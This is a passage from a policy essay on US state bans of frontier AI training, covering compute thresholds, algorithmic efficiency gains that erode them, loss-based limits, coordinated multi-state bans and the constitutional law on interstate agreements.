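The campaign group ControlAI has made a similar argument against banning new data centers in the United States. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour say that companies would respond by using existing data centers, building new ones abroad and putting more money into better algorithms. They oppose a national ban on new data centers partly because they think it would weaken the country against China. But they favor countries banning superintelligence on their own, because they consider it dangerous to whoever builds it. A state ban on frontier training falls between the two policies because it targets AI development directly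 but also covers many models that are far from superintelligent.

### Models under the limit

Better algorithms would weaken a ban even if no developer left the state. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and costs about $73 now. Cheaper computing probably explains some of that drop, but developers have also learned to get the same performance from fewer operations.

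On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier. The count includes reinforcement learning, and many of the models used considerably fewer than 10^26 operations, according to company statements quoted and summarized in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

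The California, New York and Illinois laws set their limit at 10^26 operations, so many of the year's most capable models may not meet those states' definition of a frontier model. A training ban with the same limit would have allowed them. The example statute's limit of 10^25 operations would catch more of them, though nobody outside Anthropic can say how many. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above that same limit.

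A lower limit would not solve the problem for long. Suppose the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^25 in two years, and the example statute would no longer forbid it. Repeatedly lowering the limit would bring in university projects and small companies, and smaller runs are easier to hide or move.

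On the forum LessWrong, the commenter backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov answered that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous abilities require. He guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had used more than 10^26 operations, perhaps 3 × 10^26. If he is right, a limit of 10^26 would still have stopped the most capable models of 2026 in the year they first appeared, even though it missed most of the others. The delay would probably be short, since efficiency gains would soon let other developers build comparable models below the limit.

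Leading developers are considering a different measurement. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. A company would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

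A clear advantage of a limit based on loss is that developers could not get around it with a more efficient algorithm. But it would ignore reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. A legislature would also have to specify the text on which developers measured loss, and prosecutors would need access to the model. A limit based on the number of training operations would be cruder but simpler.

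### Several states together

Several states together could delay frontier training more than one state could. If Indiana, Tennessee, Georgia, Ohio and Texas all passed the example statute, and counted all the computing in a run so that companies could not avoid the ban by splitting it, they would close the five gigawatt-scale sites to frontier training at once. Companies could still train in Wisconsin, Louisiana, Virginia and other states, but they would have to give up some of the computing that now serves customers. The delay could be a year or more, because no other state could quickly replace so much capacity in such large blocks.

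California, New York and Illinois seem most willing to act, and they already coordinate their AI laws. Capitol News Illinois describes the Illinois law as part of a push for a national framework led by states. But a joint training ban by those three would not affect any site in the table above. It would have much more effect if California also restricted directing training from inside the state, though that carries legal risks.

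States don't need Congress's permission to pass identical laws. The Constitution requires congressional consent for some agreements between states, but the Supreme Court has read that requirement narrowly. In *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985), the Court considered Massachusetts and Connecticut laws that let banks from other New England states buy local ones if the buyer's state allowed the same in return. The justices doubted that the two laws amounted to an agreement, and said that even if they did, Congress's consent was unnecessary because the laws did not increase the states' power at the expense of the federal government.

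A legislature worried about losing jobs for nothing could therefore pass a ban that took effect only once a certain number of other states had enacted one. Leahy and Alfour suggest the same approach for treaties between countries. However, every developer would see the state ban coming and could build elsewhere before it took effect. A bloc large enough to slow the whole industry would also burden interstate commerce more than any single state would, and would give Congress its strongest reason yet to preempt all of the bans.

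Even if every state banned frontier training, the bans would not reach the quarter of known computing power that is in other countries, including China. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office lists international agreements and export controls among the ways to stop others from building superintelligence. The federal government can use these tools but states cannot, so a state could not stop an American company from shipping its chips abroad.
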